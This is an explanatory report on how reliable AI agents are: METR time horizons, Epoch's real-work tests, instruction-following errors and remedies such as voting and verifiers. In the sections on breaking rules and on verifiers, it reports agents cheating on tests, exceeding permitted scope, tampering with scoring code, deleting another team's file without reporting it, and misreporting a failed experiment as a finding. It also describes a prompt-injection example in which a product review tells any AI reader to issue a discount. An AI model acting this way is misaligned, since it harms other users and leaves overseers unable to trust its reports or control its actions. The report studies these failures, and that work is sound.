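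METR times people who, like a freelancer or a recent hire, are new to the task. An employee who already knows the code may finish a "two-hour" task much sooner, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon may not be able to do a day of that employee's work.

### From one hour to 27

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours at a 50% success rate on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour.

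METR needed the harder tasks because the best models could already do most of the old ones. In May 2026, it warned that its existing task set could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

Horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. Part of this difference may come from the method. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks. Under a steep logistic curve, such failures would be almost impossible, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to allow for them.

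METR tested how results on short tasks affect its horizon estimates by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the only change was to turn failures into passes.

The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR left out the tasks that are publicly available online, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, to just over seven hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the fall only shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

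The human times are also a weak point. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The changes raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%, to 214 minutes. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the task lengths in the November set are also estimates. METR's researchers have found that such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of three or four.

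*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a central estimate of 12 hours for the length of task Opus 4.6 can complete, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. She also gives a simple count, which is easier to interpret. Of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and 4 reliably.

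The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those completion times, as large as the usual spread between people, would make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

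### Estimating the horizon at 99%

A shop can't let half of its refunds go wrong, and for many products even an 80% success rate is too low. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model for calculating time horizons at higher success rates. It applies the p^n argument to minutes instead of steps, assuming that the agent runs the same risk of failure in each minute a person would need for the task.

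Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life. If h is the 50% horizon, an agent completes half of the tasks of length h, a quarter of those twice as long and an eighth of those three times as long:

p = 0.5^(t/h)

Solving for the length at success rate s gives:

H = h × ln(s) / ln(0.5)

At 99%, ln(s)/ln(0.5) is about 0.0145, so a 27-hour horizon shrinks to about 23 minutes.

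The statistical model overestimates the 80% horizon for both GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. From GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes, it predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. For Opus 4.6 it predicts almost four hours, but METR's figure was a little over one. Its estimate of 23 minutes is therefore probably too long.

The model also underestimates success rates on long tasks. It predicts that GPT-5 has a 2% chance of completing a task of twelve and a half hours, compared with about 20% on METR's curve. Cotra points out that agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months, although the results were imperfect.

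Both errors make sense if tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. The agent then fails some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length and completes some very long ones that happen to suit it.

Other curves allow for this. METR has tried a Weibull curve, in which the risk of failure can rise or fall during a task, and found that it predicts results on unseen tasks about as well as the logistic curve. Both curves in the table have shapes based on GPT-5's horizons at 50% and 80%, scaled to a 50% horizon of 27 hours. Newer models' curves may have a different shape.

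| Success rate | Half-life model | Logistic curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.8 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |

The estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of eight, and METR doesn't publish a measured figure. Measuring one accurately would take many more tasks. They would have to be very short, and short tasks are harder to design and harder to time people on reliably. The result would also depend more on the choice of method and on any broken tasks. For example, if faulty scoring code rejected correct work on 2% of tasks at every length, even a perfect agent would score 98% and have no 99% horizon.

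A fitted curve can be badly wrong at high success rates. In METR's altered data for Opus 4.6, the agent never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, yet the logistic formula gives it a 99% horizon of only about four minutes.

Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. All three estimates of the 99% horizon fall in the range where difficulty hardly changes, so an agent that achieves 99% on three-minute tasks may do almost as well on 23-minute ones.

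METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the trends at 50% and 80% have been very similar. If so, and if the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, a 99% horizon of 23 minutes would reach eight hours in about 16 months. A 99% horizon of three minutes would take about 26 months.

People don't always meet a 99% standard either. METR mentions research suggesting that people fail at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks.

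### Work without an answer key

These horizons all come from tasks that code can score. Such tasks also suit reinforcement learning, which needs a clear reward. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where feedback is slow or unclear, as when a researcher chooses a new direction and learns only much later whether it was good.

METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

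The newest models are getting better at this kind of work. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year ago it rated every model clearly below it. METR has only a few such tasks, so it can't say how fast models are improving at them.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on work its own staff do regularly. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks in five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects. They scored the output against the criteria Epoch applies to its employees, where 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score in October, at 65%.

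Although the work scored 65%, Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of it if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The finding looks like a normal result, so someone would have to check how the experiment was set up to notice the mistake.

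Fable 5.1 had trouble with design. Even with many examples of Epoch's style, it produced a graph too cluttered to read easily. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis, where the tasks are clearly defined.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two newer ones in its title. None of the six met Epoch's employee standard.

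But Epoch's test tends to understate progress. Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models master, models will keep failing the test no matter how much of the staff's work they take over.

### Benchmark hours and office minutes

The widest reported gap between benchmarks and ordinary work comes from the author and investor Ramez Naam. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI for real work.

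At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon for the same models was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models at the start of September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, though Faisal gives 16 minutes for OpenAI after an adjustment. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the forecasts did between June and October.

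The 26.7-hour figure is a prediction, not a METR measurement. It comes from a method that estimates METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It is an 80% horizon, yet it is almost as long as the longest 50% horizon that METR reported in November. On the curves in the table, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly 5 to 9 hours, which is 25 to 45 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The ratio of 133 is therefore probably far too high, while 33 is plausible.

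Naam's figures for Google come from the document Google published with Gemini 4 Argon. Those for OpenAI come from the company's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), a report on how coding agents are speeding up its research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. Results also varied widely by kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a model after training).

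Naam's ratios would be much smaller at 50% success. If the two-to-four-hour tasks took three hours on average, a logistic curve through 80% success at 12 minutes and 46% at three hours crosses 50% at a little over two hours. METR's 27 hours is about twelve times as long. The gap is wider at 80% because OpenAI's agents also fail a fair number of short tasks.

This helps to reconcile Naam's 12 minutes with OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which announced that the company had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can complete some tasks of that length and still fail one in five that take 12 minutes.

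METR warns against applying its time horizons to ordinary work. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs depend on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and other people. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Naam's criticism therefore applies mainly to forecasters who extend METR's trend to real jobs.

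Naam lists three objections that others have made to his comparison. One is that the Epoch index may not be the best measure, and METR's November results support this for his largest ratios. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, which is also why Naam used little or no Anthropic data.

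The remaining objection is that some of the tasks may have been impossible. If one task in ten were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Under the half-life model, that would cut its 80% horizon almost in half. If more than one task in five were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any task length.

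## Instruction-following errors

An instruction-following error occurs when a model breaks an instruction that it had and was able to follow. These errors range from a reply that runs a few words too long to an agent that deletes another team's files. For example, a refund assistant can have the correct returns policy, track the details of a customer's case to the end, and still send the money to a card that the policy rules out.

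### What counts as an error

Suppose the shop tells its assistant to keep every reply under 60 words, and a customer gets one of 75. An engineer fixing this should first consider other explanations.

The model may be unable to count words. She can check by giving it only that rule, with an easy question, and running it several times. If it never succeeds, the shop needs a different rule or some ordinary code to count the words. Models can follow many other rules, but not reliably. According to *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o always avoided commas when that was its only rule, but it wrote the required number of sentences only 73% of the time.

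An instruction may be ambiguous. For example, "under 60 words" may or may not include the greeting and signature. If two careful people would read a rule differently, a reply that fits either reading is not an error, and the shop should reword the rule.

The model may also have a good reason to refuse, as when an operator instructs it to falsely tell customers that their refund requests are with Finance.

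Finally, instructions can contradict each other, so that no reply satisfies them all. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) lists 22 rules that a program can check. One sets a maximum of 50 words and another a minimum of 150. One requires valid JSON, a standard data format, and another requires the reply to begin with "Answer:". Contradictions like these are obvious in a list but easy to miss in instructions that several people at a shop have added to over months.

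### Five forms

The errors that remain take five main forms, which the refund assistant can illustrate:

- It breaks a format rule. The shop's software expects a bare order number, but the assistant writes "Order no. 48213", and the software rejects it.
- It drops one of many rules. The reply follows nineteen instructions and leaves out the return address.
- It forgets a rule later in the conversation. A customer says at the start that she can't take phone calls, and thirty messages later the assistant offers to ring her.
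- It obeys the wrong instruction when two conflict. The policy forbids refunds after 30 days, a customer insists on one after 45, and the assistant agrees.
- It overrides a prohibition to finish the task. The assistant must not change an order without the customer's confirmation, but she has stopped replying, so it makes the change and closes the case.

Formatting errors are usually easy to detect because the software that reads the output rejects it. It is harder to notice when a model has done something it was told not to do, because the task looks finished.

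### Format rules

For some years the usual test of whether models follow format rules was IFEval, which has 25 kinds of rule that short programs can check. Models with only 2 billion parameters now score above 80% on it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) showed that this was partly because models had learned those 25 kinds of rule. The paper introduced IFBench, a test with 58 other kinds. Each of its 300 prompts combines a real user's request with one or two rules, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

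Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page ranks Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each, so even the leader fails about one prompt in six. IFBench's rules are deliberately awkward, so a business that only wants short replies and bullet points should see fewer failures. But IFBench has been public since mid-2025, and some of the rise may come from training on similar rules, as happened with IFEval.

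Training on checkable rules improves instruction following. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters using reinforcement learning, with a program checking each rule, and its IFBench score rose from 28.9 to 45.9. But a closely related model fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, which measures the general quality of answers. One of their examples, a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, shows why. Many models write a good recipe but repeat words, while the specially trained models tend to follow the rule at the expense of the recipe. Developers have to decide how much answer quality to trade for following instructions more strictly.

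### Twenty rules at once

If a model follows each of twenty rules 98% of the time, and the failures are independent, it follows all twenty in about 67% of its outputs (0.98^20). At that rate, an assistant that handles 2,000 refund conversations a day for a shop would break at least one rule in about 665 of them. To follow all twenty rules in 99% of conversations, it would have to follow each one 99.95% of the time.

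The independent case is close to the worst one. The share of outputs that follow every rule would be 60% if no two failures ever occurred in the same output, and 98% if the failures always occurred together. Real assistants will be somewhere between these limits, so an engineer has to count fully correct outputs as well as measure the success rate for each rule.

Rules also differ in how hard they are to follow. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided a list of forbidden keywords more than 99% of the time. But they avoided unsupported superlatives only 71% and 75% of the time, respectively, and hit a target readability range 54% and 60% of the time. In a set of twenty rules, one as hard as the readability target lowers the chance of following them all more than the other nineteen combined, if each of those succeeds 98% of the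 time.

Adding rules can also make a model less likely to follow each existing one. IFScale, a 2025 test from Distyl AI, asks a model to write a business report that includes every keyword on a list. The list grows to 500 keywords, so the test separates the effect of the number of rules from the difficulty of any one rule. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues reported in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025) that the best of 20 models included 68% of the keywords at full length, missing about 160. Models tended to favour instructions earlier in the list. These were models from 2025, and few products need 500 rules in one reply.

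The agent instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025), a test of instruction following, average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. A model that followed each constraint 98% of the time would follow all 12 about 78% of the time. *AGENTIF* found that models rarely follow the longest instructions perfectly and advises developers to avoid them.

Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, tested prompts with up to ten instructions and found that tension between the instructions was an important reason for the falling scores. For example, a rule to be brief and a rule to explain every charge on an invoice don't contradict each other, but each makes the other harder to follow.

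### Rules that get lost along the way

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models perform when a user gives instructions bit by bit. The researchers took complete requests from existing benchmarks, split them into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower than when the user gave the whole request at once. With all the pieces in a single message, the models did nearly as well as on the original request, so most of the loss came from spreading the pieces over several messages.

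The models' best attempts got only a little worse, but their results varied much more from run to run. The models often guessed at details the user had not given yet, wrote a full answer too early, and then relied on it when new information arrived. The study mostly measures this failure to revise, which is slightly different from forgetting a rule. A shop could reduce such failures by having its assistant collect all the details of a return before proposing anything.

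The models in that study are also from 2025. The best agents in Vending-Bench 2 now work steadily through thousands of messages, but the test measures how much money they make, so it can't show whether they still follow every instruction from the first day.

A rule can also disappear from the context. When a long case fills the context window, the harness may replace older messages with a summary. A summary of a refund case is likely to keep the order number and the customer's complaint, but it may omit her request not to be phoned, since nothing in the case has depended on it so far. Chen and colleagues note that shortening the context this way carries some risk of errors, and they list drifting from the original goal among the typical failures of long tasks.

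When a summary drops a rule, the harness is at fault. Developers can prevent this by keeping standing rules outside the part of the context that the harness summarizes, so the model receives them in full at every step.

### Whose instruction counts

A shop's assistant receives text from at least three sources: the shop's instructions, the customer's messages, and the documents and web pages that its tools return. Developers generally train models to put the shop's instructions above the customer's and to treat documents as information, not as instructions. But all the text reaches the model through the same context window, and the ranking is a learned tendency that can fail.

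Attackers create some conflicts deliberately. In an indirect prompt injection, they hide an instruction in a document or web page. For example, an attacker might write in a product review that any AI reading it must issue a discount. The assistant fails if it obeys. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a set of tests by the security company Gray Swan that includes such attacks. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant, while attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded in 94.3% of cases when the attacker had 15 attempts.

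OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did best in the same company's test of whether agents cheat to finish a task, and Gemini models did worse. A shop that used only one of these results to choose a model could badly misjudge how that model did in the other test.

### Breaking a rule to finish the job

Training can reward finishing a task even when the model breaks a rule to do it. In a hypothetical example, an agent completes 60% of its training tasks if it respects a restriction and 90% if it ignores it. The agent earns one point for each completed task and loses one for each violation that a monitor catches. Ignoring the restriction then earns more on average unless the monitor catches at least 30% of violations. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training under such conditions can teach a model to treat safety rules as obstacles.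 The argument is about incentives and does not show how often current training has this effect.

There is good evidence that models sometimes break rules they have understood. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, defining cheating as leaving the permitted scope or taking an explicitly prohibited action. It did not prompt any model to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. A clearer rule or a better memory would not obviously have helped in these cases. AISI used another language model to find the cheating and treats its counts as lower limits because that model may have missed some.

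Agents can also pick up cheating from other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. A company that runs teams of agents therefore can't rely on rejecting bad work to stop cheating from spreading if other agents can still read that work.

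Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, compares how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

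These are the rates for nine of the 20 models, from the tracker and from Faisal's article:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance, but the order near the top is uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Every scenario has to offer a tempting shortcut, so the rates don't show how often an agent would cheat in typical office work. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

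Newer models from the same company tend to do better. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, which suggests that developers can reduce this kind of error, though they have not eliminated it. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had often worked around restrictions during tests and internal use instead of stopping.

### Knowing when to stop

Following the rules sometimes means leaving a task unfinished. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 97 data-analysis tasks based on quality control in factories. For example, before an engineer analyses why parts vary in size, she has to check the gauge that measured them. If the gauge accounts for more than 30% of the variation, the measurements are useless for this purpose, and she should stop or get better data.

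The benchmark pairs tasks that are identical until such a check. The agent should continue in the version where the data pass, and stop or take a different route in the one where they fail. An agent that always stops does as badly as one that never stops.

Across 13 models, agents made the right choice in 92% of the cases where they should have continued, but in only 19% of the cases where they should have stopped or diverted. The second figure was between 10% and 25% for every model. The agents often had the information they needed. In 272 of the cases where they should have stopped or diverted, they correctly worked out the result of the check, but they still made the wrong choice in 201 of them.

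The 19% is a strict measure, because an agent fails if it runs a forbidden calculation, even if it leaves the result out of its report. So Peng and colleagues also had quality-control experts read a sample of reports from 11 of the models. The experts judged that the reports acted on invalid evidence in an estimated 47% of these cases, with an interval from 31% to 61%. This figure is more relevant to a factory manager who only reads the report, and it is still very high.

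Not all of these failures are strictly instruction-following errors. The rules come from engineering standards, and an agent may not have known that they applied. The researchers changed the instructions to distinguish not knowing that a rule applied from failing to follow it.

Telling the agents that stopping for a good reason counted as completing the task raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on stop-or-divert decisions from 23% to 79%, but lowered its accuracy on decisions to continue from 82% to 67%. On stop-or-divert decisions, DeepSeek-v4-pro stayed at 23%, and 12 of the 13 models remained below 50%. Pressure to finish therefore explains much of GPT-6 Astra's failure but little of most other models' failures.

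In a smaller experiment with these two models, the researchers stated the rules in the prompt. DeepSeek-v4-pro's accuracy on the stop-or-divert decisions rose by 25 points, to 44%, and it continued correctly about as often as before. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on decisions to continue fell by 42 points, with no clear gain on the stop-or-divert decisions. The same sentence in a prompt can help one model and make another far too cautious, so a company has to retest its instructions whenever it changes models.

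### What firmer prompts and fixed formats repair

Prompts work best when they supply information the model lacked. In a further set of genetics tasks, Peng and colleagues compared instructions that gave only the pass mark for each check with instructions that also said what to do after a failure. One check was whether patients and healthy volunteers differed in ancestry, which can create false links between genes and disease. Three models together made the right decision in four of six failed checks when told what to do after a failure, and in none when given only the pass mark. Six decisions are very few, but the lesson is easy to apply. For example, "Returns are allowed within 30 days" is a weaker instruction than "If more than 30 days have passed, do not file the return; tell the customer why and offer to pass the case to a colleague."

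Repeating a rule more insistently helps less. Warnings during the task added only five points to DeepSeek-v4-pro's accuracy, which could be due to chance. In tests by Elder and colleagues, a second pass that revises the finished answer raised the share of followed instructions by up to 7 points with two instructions and up to 4 points with ten. A prompt can't do much about a model that recites a prohibition and then ignores it, but a limit on permissions outside the model, such as a refund function that rejects the wrong card, doesn't depend on what the model chooses.

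Developers can enforce format rules much more reliably with software that, before picking each token, sets the probability of any token that would break the required format to zero. If the format calls for a number, the model can't write "about a month". The result always fits the format unless the reply is cut off early. For data that a program will read, this practically eliminates the first of the five forms of error, but it can't easily enforce a rule about the tone of a letter.

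A fixed format constrains the form of an answer, but the model still chooses the content. Suppose the shop requires each refund decision to contain an order number, an amount and one of two payment methods, "original payment" or "gift card". The assistant can fill in all three fields in the required format and still give the wrong order number. The format may even make the error harder to spot, because the software accepts the record and there is no odd-sounding sentence for a person to notice.

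A required output format can also cause errors. If it demands a return limit in days and has no option for a policy that doesn't mention one, an assistant that would otherwise have pointed out the omission has to supply a number. A developer can allow "not stated" as a value, but the model still has to choose it when the policy gives no limit.

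## What retries, checkers, decomposition and human review can repair

Retrieval can supply a missing fact, and a firmer prompt can supply a missing instruction, but a model that has both still gets some answers wrong. A developer can then ask the model several times, check its work, split the job into small steps, add human review or limit what the model can do. Each remedy works only under certain conditions.

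### Voting

Suppose a shop's AI assistant is right 90% of the time, and the shop asks it each question three times and takes the majority answer. If the errors are independent, at least two of the three answers are right 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2% of the time. If the assistant gives the same wrong answer all three times whenever it gets a question wrong, accuracy stays at 90%.

Voting can also lower accuracy. If the model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, a majority vote over three answers is right only 35% of the time. Voting therefore repairs scattered errors on questions that the model usually gets right.

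Many errors recur when a model is asked the same question again. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed data from 53 students who had asked models each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 is an older model, and the prompts did not ask it to reason step by step. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, the error rate among its high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%.

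Coding agents can be just as consistently wrong. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 real software bugs. GPT-5 submitted a fix every time, but only 44% of its fixes passed the project's tests. On 19 of the bugs, all five fixes failed, so voting among them could not have produced a correct one. The failed fixes for a bug tended to resemble one another, which suggests that the agent had misread the bug the same way each time, though any two fixes for one bug will share some code. Asking GPT-5 to state its understanding of the bug before editing raised its success rate by less than two percentage points.

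Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of models:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

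For nine models, this gives about 2.2. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. An answer counted as right if it matched the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

Including weaker models can also make a vote less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

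When every model is wrong, no vote can be right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested missed 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no vote among them could score above 94.8%. (A wrong answer key would have the same effect.)

Choosing models that differ helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), panels selected for diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally able panels on all ten benchmarks. On the graduate-level science questions, they gave 7.3 wrong answers per 100, compared with 9.3 for the other panels. A company can test whether voting suits its work by comparing a vote with its best single model on a few hundred cases with known answers.

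### What a verifier lets through

A verifier can reject a wrong answer even if the model gives it every time. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds and gets 10% of them wrong, and a verifier catches 80% of the errors but wrongly flags 5% of the correct refunds.

| | Passes | Goes to review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refunds | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong refunds | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

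Of the 875 refunds that pass, 20 are wrong, or about 2.3%. Staff have to review the other 125, which is 12.5% of all refunds.

The verifier has to catch 80% of this agent's own mistakes, not 80% of mistakes in general. If the verifier is a second model that misreads the returns policy the same way the agent does, it might catch only 40%. Then 60 wrong refunds pass, and 6.6% of the refunds that pass are wrong.

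Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both will accept 0.5% of them when their errors are independent. If the weaker model also made every error the better one makes, both would accept 5%. At an error correlation of 0.25, about what the researchers measured for the written answers of open-weight models, both would accept 2.1%, about four times the independent rate.

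Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but had little effect on shared errors. In one set of measurements, based on the models' internal activity, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, while the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another set, that share rose slightly. The models' individual error rates mattered more, so a company choosing a verifier should put accuracy ahead of using a different developer.

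Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. The tester asks each model about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The check can't detect a model that rejects the true claim and accepts the false one, because those answers are consistent.

### Trying again after a rejection

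Instead of sending flagged refunds to staff, the shop could have the agent try again until the verifier accepts the result. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that the verifier then limits the success rate. If the agent is right with probability p on each attempt, and the verifier accepts correct work at rate τ and wrong work at rate f, success can't exceed:

τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

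In the refund example, this is 0.855/0.875, or 97.7%. Three attempts are enough to reach 97.5% and leave almost nothing for staff to review.

That result assumes that the agent could get any refund right on another attempt. Suppose instead that it handles 900 refunds correctly every time and always fails on the other 100. Each new attempt at those 100 is another chance for the verifier to accept a wrong refund. If the verifier judges each attempt independently, 20 wrong refunds pass after one attempt and about 49 after three. With unlimited attempts, all 100 would eventually pass. The shop should therefore cap retries and send the remaining cases to staff.

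Retries can also make right answers wrong. Hegde (2026) shows in *Detection Is Not Enough* that retrying flagged answers raises accuracy only if the share of flags that are correct exceeds D/(R + D), where R is the share of wrong answers that a retry repairs and D is the share of right answers that it damages. In the refund example, 64% of the flags are correct (80 of 125). If a retry repairs 30% of wrong refunds and damages 10% of right ones, the threshold is 25% and retrying raises accuracy. If it repairs only 5% and still damages 10%, the threshold is 67% and retrying lowers accuracy. A retry probably works better if the agent first gets new information, such as an error message.

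Rejecting work without retrying it can also lower the success rate. Iyengar reports that a coding agent fixed 32.5% of bugs in one attempt, but only 25.1% after a model filtered its fixes, because the filter rejected good ones. Filtering can still be the right choice when a wrong fix does more harm than no fix.

### Compilers, tests, proof checkers and judges

Verifiers differ in what a pass establishes.

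| Verifier | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The code follows the rules of its programming language | What the program does |
| Tests | The program gives the expected results in the tested cases | Other cases, or the expected results themselves |
| Proof checker | Every step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement matches the question people meant to ask |
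| Second model as judge | The judge found the work acceptable | Anything the judge overlooks or misreads |

The first three are ordinary programs, so a persuasive explanation can't sway them. But they only handle work that a program can check, which excludes a polite letter to a customer. A judge can assess almost anything, though less dependably. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems convinced at least six of eight judges. Asking more judges helped, however, on the graduate-level science questions.

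Programs and judges tend to err in opposite directions. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), a strict program for comparing mathematical answers rejected some correct ones because it could not parse them, while a judge gave credit for unfinished work. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) reports that on coding tasks, running some tests and using the best single judge each beat every panel of judges. The tests had an advantage because they came from the larger set used to decide whether code was correct.

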